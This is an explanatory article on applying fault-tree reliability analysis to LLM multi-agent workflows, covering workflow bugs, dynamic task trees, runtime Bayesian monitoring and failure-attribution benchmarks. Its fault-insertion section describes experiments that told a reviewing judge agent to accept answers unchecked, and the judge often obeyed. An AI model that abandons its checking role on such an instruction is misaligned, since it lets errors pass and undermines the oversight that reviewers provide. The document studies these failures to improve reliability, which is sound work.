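Other bugs occur when several steps save results in the same place at the same time. Depending on the settings, the system may keep all the results or let one overwrite the others, and the graph looks the same either way. Chen and colleagues found such a bug in an example workflow from NVIDIA, in which parallel steps summarised parts of a batch and could overwrite each other's summaries or crash the run.

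The same bug could break the vote in the towns question. If the three answers about X overwrite one another, the voter receives only one. The fault tree would still contain a 2-out-of-3 gate, but an error in that one answer would be fatal. With every error at 5%, the root would be wrong 22.6% of the time instead of 19.1%.

Chen and colleagues built a tool, APSIS, that searches for such bugs before a workflow runs. It converts the program into a graph and adds labels for behaviour, such as whether a step requires a certain input and how the system merges simultaneous results. It then looks for 12 patterns of error. The researchers tested it on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each:

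| Method | Share of faulty workflows detected | Share of corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| Three language models acting as judges | 77% to 88% | 49% to 67% |

Without the behaviour labels, APSIS detected only 50% of the faulty workflows. For bugs involving shared data, the labels raised the detection rate from 31% to 81%. APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real projects, and the developers confirmed or fixed all of them.

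An analyst who draws a fault tree from the connections alone is therefore likely to miss many causes. The tree also needs to show what each step does when an input is missing, late or overwritten, the kind of information HiP-HOPS records for each component. The one-quarter figure applies only to reported workflow bugs. The study excluded poor answers from models, so it does not show what share of wrong root answers comes from the workflow's structure.

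APSIS can analyse a workflow in which a model chooses the next step, provided the program lists the choices in advance. It treats every listed choice as possible. If it cannot determine where a connection leads, it treats the connection as unsafe.

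## Trees whose structure is decided during the run

Many agents choose their sub-questions while they work, so an analyst has no finished diagram to turn into a fault tree before the run.

For example, in the question about the two towns, suppose X grew by 12%, from 50,000 to 56,000 people, but 4,000 of the added residents live in a village that X absorbed during the decade. Within its old boundaries, X grew by 4%. If the question means growth within fixed boundaries, the right answer is Y, which grew by 9%. In one run, the model detects a sudden jump in X's population, searches for the cause and adds a sub-question about the old boundaries. In another run, it does not detect the jump, compares 12% with 9% and answers X.

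Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, distinguish between a template, a realised graph and a trace. A template is the reusable design of a workflow. A realised graph is the set of steps and connections that one run actually uses, and a trace is the record of what happened in that run. A template may contain branches, such as an instruction to retry once if a search fails, and still be static, because its developers wrote the branches in advance. A workflow is dynamic if the system selects, generates or edits part of its structure for a particular run. How the structure arises determines when an analyst can draw the fault tree:

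| How the structure arises | When the analyst can draw the fault tree |
|---|---|
| Developers fix a template, perhaps with branches | Before any run |
| The system selects parts of a prepared graph | Before any run, with a switch for each optional part |
| The system generates a graph and then follows it | After the planning, but before the first step |
| The system edits the graph as it works | After the run |

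### What engineers can already handle

An error can change which steps come later. If the model misreads the village's 4,000 people as 400, it finds no jump and never checks the boundaries. A milder version of this problem occurs in engineering when a main pump fails and a standby takes over, so that the next failure happens in a system with different parts in use. Stamatelatos and colleagues define the second input of an AND gate as "B given the occurrence of A" if A changes the system. They draw the two orders separately because B may have different causes once A has happened.

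With more events, each "given" has to include everything that happened before. Five events can occur in 120 orders, so the diagram soon becomes unmanageable, but the analyst can still draw it in principle if they can list what might follow each failure. If a model can respond to an error with a sub-question that nobody foresaw, the analyst cannot draw it at all, because there is no known event B to put under the gate.

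Different runs can also have different fault trees. Similarly, a spacecraft may need different equipment during ascent, orbit and entry, so Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a separate fault tree for each phase. The calculation then has to carry failures forward, because a component that is broken in orbit may have failed during ascent. A wrong sub-answer likewise stays wrong when later steps use it.

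If an agent always uses one of a few known trees, the analyst can average over them. Suppose 70% of runs take four steps and 30% take eight, each step is wrong 5% of the time, and every error is fatal. The root answer is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.185 + 0.3 × 0.337 = 0.231. If early errors make the longer tree more likely, the calculation has to include that. Agents and missions again differ in degree, although mission planners know the order of the phases before launch and an agent's developers may not know the order of its steps.

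A sub-question that the model never generates is harder to deal with, because the tree has no node for it. Engineers do include omissions in their trees, such as somebody forgetting to open a valve after a test. But they know about that step from the test procedure, and no such procedure exists for an agent that generates its own steps.

The analyst can add a basic event to every split for the case where the sub-questions would not settle the original question even if all the answers were right. This puts the failure in the right place but does not identify the missing question, and the analyst cannot tell from the trace alone how likely the event is. An incomplete split is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, and ignoring that difference makes careless runs look better. If each step has a 5% chance of a fatal error, the calculated failure probability is 18.5% for a four-step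 run that omits the question about boundaries and 22.6% for a five-step run that includes it.

Failure rates are also hard to collect when a step occurs only once. Engineers have the same problem with new designs and unusual human actions. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise them to use data on similar equipment or the same type of human action, and expert judgement if necessary. They warn that uncertainty about whether these data apply can matter much more than sampling error.

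The same approach can work for sub-questions. If 12 of 300 checked population figures were wrong, 4% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong, even for a town nobody has asked about before. Tunctürk and colleagues group an agent's tasks into classes of similar difficulty, and their statistical model uses data from other classes to inform its estimates for classes with few tests. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) attaches a success rate to each reusable skill, such as a written procedure for a particular job, and updates that rate from runs whose outcomes are checked externally.

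To use such a rate in advance, the analyst must recognise the class before knowing the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues grouped chemicals by their number of hazard statements, but that number is part of what the agent has to find out. They suggest that a system in regular use would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule. One-off steps therefore differ from repeated ones only in degree, except when a sub-question is so unusual that it belongs to no known class.

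### Two systems that branch as they work

*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents OneManCompany, a system that organises AI agents like the staff of a company. A person acts as chief executive and sets a project. A supervising agent splits the project into subtasks and assigns them to other agents, which may split them further. A split has no fixed limit on its number of subtasks. The system can also recruit agents with skills the team lacks. A reviewer, typically the agent in charge of the parent task, accepts or rejects each result. After a rejection, the system tries a new split of the same task, which makes the tree grow.

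Some rules stay the same however the tree grows:

- A task is complete only when all its subtasks are complete.
- If one task depends on another, it cannot start until a reviewer has accepted the other's result.
- Tasks cannot depend on each other in a loop.
- By default, a task goes to a higher supervisor after three rounds of review and fails after an hour. The whole project pauses if it exceeds its budget.

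A task fails if any of its subtasks fails, so the analyst knows in advance that every split will become an OR gate in the fault tree. Review adds an AND gate, since a wrong result gets through only if an agent errs and the reviewer misses the error. If 2% of accepted results are still wrong and errors are independent, a project with ten subtasks has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong result.

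Yu and colleagues say that these rules prevent the system from silently dropping a subtask, but the rules protect only subtasks that exist. If the supervising agent forgets to create one, the project can finish without it, and the reviewer may be the same agent that forgot it. The limits on time and cost ensure that the work ends, but they don't ensure that the result is right.

OneManCompany had a success rate of 84.67% on PRDBench, a collection of 50 software projects. This was 15.48 percentage points above the best earlier result. The comparison covers the whole system, including the agents it recruited, so it does not show how much the growing task tree contributed.

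The developers of Asthana and colleagues' coding system write all its branching rules. During a run, the program chooses a branch according to whether an output passed its format check, whether its content meets a condition such as a minimum confidence, and which subtasks are complete. The researchers call this "runtime-structured", but Yue and colleagues would class it as static because every branch exists before the run. An analyst could therefore draw the system's fault tree in advance. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rules may not carry over to task graphs that a system derives automatically.

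### Drawing the tree after the run

Once a run is over, the analyst can see from its trace which steps took place and draw a fault tree for that run. Engineers also use fault trees after a failure, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend them for diagnosing it and choosing the most effective remedy.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes CHIEF, a tool that reconstructs the structure of a multi-agent run from its log. It first retrieves examples of similar tasks that people have solved step by step. A language model uses these examples to divide the run into subtasks, then compares the subtasks with the log and revises any that do not match.

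This recovers the steps that the run contained, which no diagram drawn in advance could provide. But comparing the steps with the log also makes it harder to find missing ones. If an example suggested a sub-question about town boundaries, the check would remove it because the log contains no such step.

A tree drawn afterwards also doesn't reliably show what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Cut sets describe the effect of changing one component while the structure stays the same. Suppose the model misread 4,000 as 400, detected no jump and named the wrong town. Correcting that number in the recorded tree changes nothing, because no later step uses it. In a real rerun, the correct number might lead the model to ask about boundaries and reach the right answer. Finding out requires restarting the agent from that point.

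The next run may have an entirely different tree, so one trace is little help in predicting it. Many traces are more useful because they show how often each type of step goes wrong and how often the model splits a question.

### Analysing the rule that generates trees

With such frequencies, an analyst can study the rule that produces the trees instead of any particular tree. As an illustration, suppose each step errs with probability e and splits its question in two with probability a. If it does not split the question, it answers directly. If it does, both sub-answers have to be right. The probability s of a right root answer then satisfies

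s = (1 − e)[(1 − a) + a·s²].

The factor 1 − e is the probability that the step itself makes no mistake. The square bracket covers the step's two options. It can answer directly, which requires nothing else, or split the question, which requires two correct sub-answers. Each sub-answer is correct with probability s, because each sub-question starts a new tree of the same kind. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) multiplies probabilities in the same way for two agents whose outputs are both necessary.

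The equation is quadratic, and the relevant solution is

s = {1 − √[1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − e)²]} / [2a(1 − e)].

If each step errs 1% of the time, the results are:

| Probability of splitting, a | Average number of steps | Probability of a right root answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.976 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 0.868 |
| 0.6 | Infinite | 0.637 |

Below a = 0.5, the average number of steps is 1 / (1 − 2a). At 0.5, half of all trees have only one step, but a few are so large that the average is infinite. At 0.6, a third of the trees would never end even if no step erred.

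How often the model splits can matter as much as its accuracy. With a = 0.4, halving the error rate lowers the probability of a wrong root answer from 4.4% to 2.3%. Reducing a to 0.3 instead lowers it to 2.4%. With a = 0.5, 1.4% of root answers would be wrong even at an error rate of one in 10,000 steps.

These figures assume that errors are independent of each other and of the decision to split, that e and a are the same everywhere in the tree, and that every error is fatal. Real questions are likely to break these assumptions, because a hard question can cause both more errors and more splits. Suppose half the questions are easy, with e = 0.005 and a = 0.3, and half are hard, with e = 0.015 and a = 0.5. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.4, but the root answer is right only 91.4% of the time instead of 95.6%. Errors with a shared cause can instead leave more root answers right, because if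 every step has to be right, errors that cluster in a few runs spoil fewer root answers than the same number spread over many.

A reliability formula can also omit the benefit a design is meant to provide. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* considers two agents that exchange work for several rounds and must both be right every time. If each is right 99% of the time, five rounds succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. Every extra round lowers this probability because the formula ignores the chance of correcting an earlier error, which is the usual reason for adding a round.

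By analysing the rule, an analyst can make a prediction before the run, which is impossible with a trace. However, this analysis does not cover individual components, so the analyst learns that the model splits too often but gets no list of cut sets and cannot tell which sub-answer to check.

### Limiting the trees in advance

Developers can make cut sets usable again by restricting which trees the model may build. If they allow at most three levels of two-way splits, only 26 tree shapes are possible, compared with 458,330 for five levels. The largest of the 26 has 15 steps, so the analyst can draw all 15 positions once and use house events to switch off those that a run does not use.

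Limiting the number of steps also limits the probability of error. If each step errs at most 1% of the time, whatever happened before it, the probability of any error in a tree of up to 15 steps is at most 15%. This is true even if the errors are not independent, and however the model decides when to split. But the 1% has to include splits that leave out a necessary question.

In the illustration with e = 0.01 and a = 0.5, a limit of three levels raises the probability of a right root answer from 0.868 to 0.961. This assumes that the model is just as accurate on questions it would have split but must answer because of the limit. It is probably less accurate on them, since they may be harder to answer directly. If it gets 30% of them wrong, the probability of a right root answer is 0.854, which is worse than with no limit. With these values of e and a, a limit at any level helps only if the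 model gets less than about 25% of such questions wrong.

Templates can also require certain sub-questions. For example, a template for comparing the growth of towns could always include a question about boundary changes. Skipping that question would be an ordinary basic event that a program could detect. This works only for questions the template's author thought of. Yue and colleagues note that fixed templates can fail when a task needs a branch nobody anticipated.

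*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used a loop in which a model repeatedly chooses the next action from a growing record of its work. The paper proposes a compromise called Graph Harness, in which a planner first writes a complete graph of steps. If a step fails, the system retries it, then attempts a local repair, and makes a new plan only if both fail. Each new plan is a separate version that cannot change, so the record shows which plan was in force at each step. An analyst could draw a fault tree for each version, just as one can be drawn for each phase of a space mission.

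Graph Harness does not let a step expand into further steps while it runs. Hu accepts this loss of flexibility and thinks a more adaptable system is better for exploratory tasks, whose structure emerges during the work. Graph Harness has no implementation yet, so its practical benefits are unknown.

### Updating probabilities during the run

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain events, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading into it. It can represent the gates of a fault tree and update its probabilities when new evidence arrives.

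In the four-step run with a 5% chance of a fatal error at each step, the root answer is wrong with probability 18.5%. Suppose a checker now examines the answer about Y. It flags 80% of wrong answers but also 10% of right ones. If it raises a flag, the probability that the answer is wrong rises from 5% to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%,

and the probability of a wrong root answer rises to 40%. If it raises no flag, these figures fall to 1.2% and 15%. The system could use them to decide whether to ask about Y again before continuing.

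Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, tried this with four agents that prepared insurance data, modelled the risk of claims, reviewed the work and explained the results. They converted the probabilities that the language model had assigned to its own words into estimates of whether each task had succeeded. In one example, most steps had a confidence of around 80%, but the workflow as a whole had only 55% because it needed several of them to succeed.

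The researchers also ran the agents on 20 altered datasets, for instance with missing values or added noise. The network's average confidence in the workflow hardly changed:

| Model | Confidence with original data | Confidence with altered data | Altered datasets in which the agents detected an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 58% | 90% |

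The model with the highest confidence detected the fewest errors. All three models are small and old, so newer ones may behave differently, but a model's confidence in its wording is weak evidence that its work is right. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor of uncertainty, not as proof of correctness.

Donaldson and colleagues' system, which answers questions from Wikipedia, had mixed results. On HotpotQA, the network assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one about 72% of the time. The generator's confidence alone did nearly as well, at 70% for one model and 71% for the other. On StrategyQA, the generator's confidence alone did better than the network, which also used less reliable signals from the planner and evaluator.

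Neither network changed shape during the run. If a reviewer sent work back or the agent searched again, the network used only the final accepted version. Tunctürk and colleagues also criticise the assumption in such networks that the rule for combining outputs never fails.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to a network that follows the run. It builds the network from the connections between agents and calculates the strength of each influence from the trace. Two agents that read the same earlier output are dependent, as are two branches of a fault tree that share a repeated event. The calculation therefore has to consider combinations of right and wrong inputs. The final agent in one of the test systems has three inputs and eight combinations, which is easy to handle, but an agent with 20 inputs would have over a million.

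Even with the right structure, some of the probabilities are hard to obtain. In *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), an agent's output is wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or a wrong input contaminates its work. Nobody knows during the run which inputs are wrong, so the system has to use indirect signals to estimate how often wrong inputs lead to wrong outputs.

Updating the tree during the run can give a warning while there is still time to act, which is its main advantage over drawing the tree afterwards. But the evidence comes only from steps the agent has taken. For example, if the model never generates a question about town boundaries, no agent reports low confidence in the missing answer.

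### Simulating many possible runs

Nuclear engineers also use dynamic event trees to analyze accidents whose course depends on earlier events. A computer simulates the physics of the plant. When the simulation reaches an uncertain event, such as a relief valve that may or may not open, the program makes a copy of the simulation for each outcome. Each copy continues with its own temperatures and pressures, which affect what happens next. The program multiplies the probabilities along each path and can drop paths that become too unlikely. The analyst specifies the possible branching points, but the simulation determines which of them occur and in what order.

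Testers could do something similar with an agent whose state they can save. Suppose they pause the model after it has answered the sub-question about X, make 20 copies with the right figure and 20 with a wrong one, and let them all finish. If the root answer is wrong in 3 copies of the first group and 14 of the second, the failure rates differ by 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. This difference estimates the sub-answer's Birnbaum importance for that wrong figure from that point in the run. It includes the effects of any extra sub-questions or corrections that the error causes, which a fixed tree would miss.

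The amount of testing grows quickly if the testers branch at every step. Ten steps with two outcomes each give 1,024 paths, and 20 steps give over a million. The testers can sample some of the paths at random, but may then miss rare failures. Reactor analysts have physical equations for the plant and a list of equipment that can fail. Testers of an AI agent have to run the agent itself and decide which errors to insert, so they learn nothing about the effects of an error that neither they nor the agent produces.

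## Finding the fatal error in failed AI runs

When a run ends in a wrong root answer, its trace often contains several errors, and correcting one of them may not be enough. A set of corrections fixes the root answer exactly when it removes at least one error from every minimal cut set that occurred. This assumes that the errors do not cancel each other out and that the corrections leave the rest of the run unchanged.

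In the question about the two towns, either a wrong answer about Y or a failed combining step is fatal on its own. If both occurred, correcting only one would not fix the final answer. The combining step would still name the wrong town even if it received the right figure for Y, and if only that step were corrected, it would still receive the wrong figure.

| Errors in the run | Minimal cut sets that occurred | Smallest corrections that rescue the run |
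|---|---|---|
| Y | {Y} | Y |
| X1 and Y | {Y} | Y |
| X1 and X2 | {X1, X2} | X1 or X2 |
| X1, X2 and X3 | All three pairs | Any two of the three |
| Y and C | {Y} and {C} | Both Y and C |

If each of the seven possible errors occurs independently with a probability of 5%, correcting one error would fix 92% of failed runs. At 30%, it would fix only 45%. Looking for a single fatal error therefore makes more sense when agents rarely err.

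### The decisive error

Most research on failed AI runs looks for a single cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, human annotators marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed, if all earlier steps stayed the same and later ones were adjusted "to ensure correctness".

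This rule selects one error even when the cut sets do not single one out. If Y and C are both wrong, correcting Y qualifies because the rule also corrects the combining step. Correcting C does not qualify, because Y came earlier and stays wrong. The rule therefore selects Y, although correcting Y alone would not have rescued the recorded run. If X1 and X2 are both wrong, correcting either would be enough, and the rule selects X1 only because it came first.

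Taken literally, the rule can even identify a harmless error as decisive. Suppose X1 and Y are wrong. The vote masks X1, so only Y causes the failure. But if every step after X1 has to be correct, Y is corrected too, and X1 counts as the decisive error. A sensible annotator would probably choose Y anyway.

Developers can instead correct a step and let the agent rerun the later ones. The agent may repeat its later mistakes, avoid them or make new ones, so a correction rescues the run only some of the time. The table compares the three ways of treating later steps, assuming the agent still has a 5% chance of error at each step it reruns.

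| Errors in the run | Correction | Later errors stay | Later steps made correct | Later steps run afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and C | Y | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds 95% of the time |
| Y and C | C | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| X1 and Y | X1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds 86% of the time |
| X1 and Y | Y | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds 95% of the time |

The 86% for X1 overstates the effect of correcting it. If the agent repeated the same later steps without correcting X1, it would succeed 77% of the time, because it would usually get Y right on the second attempt. The correction adds only about 8 percentage points. Testing corrections this way therefore also requires control runs with nothing corrected.

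### Running the agent again

Many attribution methods ask a language model to read the trace and judge what would have happened if a suspected cause had been different, without rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

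Some tools already do this, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none whose developers had reported how closely the restored runs match the original.

Their own experiment shows how a restored run can differ from the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a model. The five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing only those scores would not have revealed the problem.

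### How often methods find the annotated step

The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 identified the annotated step in only 14.2% of runs. A random guess in a nine-step run would be right 11% of the time.

The visible mistake in a failed run often results from an earlier one. In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, and another compared the rankings at step 16 but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. Step 19 then gave the answer as five instead of six. Because step 19 only repeated the error from step 16, it is a command fault.

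Two methods from 2026 try to separate the sources of failure from the symptoms by tracing which steps depend on which. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model work out how the agents should approach the task. The model doesn't see their intermediate steps at this stage, because it might accept a mistaken assumption that the rest of the trace follows consistently. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them to show whether an error carried over, a later step corrected it, or nothing used the result. These labels help rule out recoverable and inconsequential errors. Finally, the model judges whether correcting each of the top three candidates would produce the right answer.

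Rafi and colleagues define their target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which allows for cases like Y and C. In practice, they focus on single steps because Who&When has only one label per run. They acknowledge that their approach may be less precise when several errors interact.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs. One records how steps use earlier instructions and results, and the other records how suspected errors spread. For long traces, the DeFA tool reads one segment in full and summaries of the others. A language model then chooses the decisive error.

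The shorter runs in the table below come from automatically generated teams of agents and average nine steps. The longer ones come from a hand-built system and average 29 steps.

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | About 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% | About 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% | About 47% |
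| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 52.7% |

DeFA's 52.7% is the best of these results for the whole benchmark. Its answer was within three steps of the annotated step in 71.7% of runs, which may be close enough for a developer who will read that part of the trace anyway. But on runs of 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

DeFA's final candidates included the annotated step in 83.2% of runs. The links between steps clearly help. When the researchers kept the same candidates but removed the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. A stronger model may help as much as a better method, though. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 got close to DeFA without graphs, although their results come from a smaller set of test runs.

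DeFA scored much higher, 80.3%, on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the point where the failure began is known. This makes the labels more reliable but the task easier, because there is no earlier fatal error to confuse the search. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole trace, it found 17.9% of the annotated steps in *Who&When* and 69.7% in *Who&When Pro*, so most of the increase comes from the change of benchmark.

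### What the models detect

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues investigated whether models recognise fatal steps without naming them. They trained a probe for each of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of each step and scores how likely that step is to be the annotated error.

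The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the annotated step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. On the longer runs, the probe found it in 28.6% and the best prompt in 7.1%. These last two percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which case each run would account for 3.6 percentage points.

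The researchers also identified parts of the model that focus on the annotated step and used the signal from those parts to strengthen the ones that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on shorter runs to 30.2%, so at least some of the information was usable.

However, these models process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of a step contain no information about later steps. The probe therefore cannot detect whether a later step corrected the error or whether the root answer depended on it. It detects steps that resemble those annotators mark as decisive, which helps narrow the search but does not test whether correcting a step would make the run succeed.

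### Whether experts agree

All these accuracy figures depend on the annotations, and Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately examined 289 failed runs. They could mark several steps in each run, and they explained what the agent should have done instead. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps caused the failure.

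The analysts may have disagreed even though they were careful. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first and blamed the step where they didn't, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code and blamed a later step. There may be several ways to complete a task, each with its own success tree, and a step can be wrong in one and right in another. An engineer investigating the example computer doesn't have this problem, because the computer's wiring determines what it needs to work.

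In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them. They also found that language models asked several times often gave different answers that matched different experts. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were by accepting only one answer. This is plausible, although a model that can give several answers also has more chances to match one of them.

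Experts agree much better on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, annotators judged whether a coding agent's failure was due to the agent or to a defect in the task, such as an unreliable test. Their agreement was 0.929 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Several errors in one run

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) looks for all the errors in a run instead of assuming a single cause, and uses the fact that some kinds of error tend to lead to others.

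The researchers start with runs whose errors have already been labelled by category. They draw a link from category A to category B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. These links could still be coincidences, so the researchers test the most promising ones. A language model rewrites the step containing A to remove the error, and the reasoning continues from the corrected step. If B then tends to disappear, they keep the link as causal. For example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context.

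Because of these links, rescuing a run can take fewer corrections than there are separate cut sets in its trace. Suppose the combining step failed only because it received the wrong figure for Y. The trace contains two fatal errors, and correcting only the figure in the recorded tree would not rescue the run, because the combining step's error would remain. But rerunning that step with the right figure would remove both errors.

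To analyse a new run, a language model first lists the errors it can find. It then uses the graph to identify further errors that often follow from these, and checks the trace for them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the graph raised the F1 score from 33.5 to 42.1 on one part of the TRAIL benchmark. The F1 score is high only if a method finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. The graph helped most with planning and coordination errors, raising the share found from 27% to 51%.

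The graph did not help every model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with it on the same runs. The researchers had also built the graph from the runs they tested it on. When they instead built it from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, the score still improved in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 12.4 points.

EDGE identifies the kinds of error in a run much better than their locations. In the same test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of errors with both the right category and the right location rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. The experiments on links also kept all tool outputs fixed, so the method misses errors that spread through tools. For example, if a wrong search term led to a wrong page, correcting the term would not bring up the right page. Because the graph links errors to one another and not to the root answer, it does not show which combinations of errors are fatal.

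### Inserting faults on purpose

Researchers can learn more about which errors are fatal by causing them. The 2026 paper *AgenTracer* uses inserted faults and replayed runs to produce labelled examples for training a small model to find errors. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, used inserted faults to test the agents themselves. They inserted 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, each running on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3:

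- MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of steps. Its agents share a common store of messages.
- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One agent judges each answer and sends it back for revision if it finds a mistake.
- Camel shops on a simulated website, with two agents that take turns.

The researchers took the tasks that a system normally solved and counted how many it could still solve with a fault. The ranges in this table cover both models.

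| Inserted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |
| Faulty plan | 44% to 56% | Over 89% |
| Agent with a confused role | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Agent told to trust others blindly, with an error inserted upstream | 0% | 6% to 71% |

MetaGPT tolerated the message faults because its ordinary code filters out duplicates and messages meant for other agents. Both systems also handled badly formed tool calls well, since these produce an error message and a retry. Across the three systems, agents corrected every tool fault they responded to, but some of those tasks still failed, so correcting an error locally does not guarantee a correct root answer.

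Faults in the instructions did the most damage. A vague or contradictory task misleads every agent that receives it, like a bad split of the question about the two towns. The critic in Table-Critic helps less here because it receives the same faulty task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar finding from an analysis of about 10,000 runs, where a poorly specified plan did more harm than no plan.

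The arrangement of the agents made a large difference. Table-Critic's review loop often caught a faulty plan, while MetaGPT's later steps went ahead with it. When the researchers removed essential information, however, MetaGPT's agents could look it up again in their shared messages, and the system still solved over 90% of tasks. Camel, which has no shared store, solved about 67%.

Each system had a different kind of task, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the arrangement. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition. Without any fault, Camel solved 33% to 38% of its tasks, so it would probably have failed some of the tasks it had solved if it had tried them again without a fault. Its losses may therefore overstate the effect of the faults. This matters less for MetaGPT, which solved 89% to 99% of its tasks without a fault.

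A stronger model helped in some cases but not all. When Jia and colleagues inserted false information into MetaGPT, the system still solved 45% of tasks with GPT-5 but only 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at detecting that the information conflicted with the original task.

The order reversed in the blind-trust test, in which the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept all answers without checking them and then inserted an error into an answer. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6% of the tasks, because the judge usually followed the instruction. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 71%, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked the answer. In a fault tree, the wrong answer and the disabled judge would be a cut set of order two. The experiment inserted the wrong answer and tried to disable the judge, but with DeepSeek-V3 the judge often kept checking. Both models date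 from before 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

The source of a claim may also affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematics and logic in which researchers presented identical wrong claims as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate of explicit corrections was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims were not presented as the model's own thoughts. An agent that reviews its own work may therefore miss an error that it would catch in someone else's.

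### Whether the same kinds of step are fatal each time

If agents had stable cut sets, the same errors would be fatal in every run of the same system. Only the most and least harmful of the inserted faults came close to this consistency. In MetaGPT, blind trust combined with an upstream error was always fatal, and repeated messages were almost always harmless. But with DeepSeek-V3, a faulty plan ruined 56% of the tasks that MetaGPT would otherwise have solved.

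Errors that look serious are common even in runs that succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that failures to verify work were frequent in successful runs classified with MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. A missing check matters only if there is an error it would have caught, so it usually belongs to a cut set with at least one other event.

Giving each kind of error a probability of being fatal therefore fits the evidence better than a fixed list of cut sets. Developers can estimate these probabilities by inserting faults, and use them to decide where to put a check. They would have to repeat the tests after changing the arrangement or the model. In Table-Critic, for example, the same combination of a wrong answer and an instruction not to check it was fatal in 29% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and in 94% with GPT-5.
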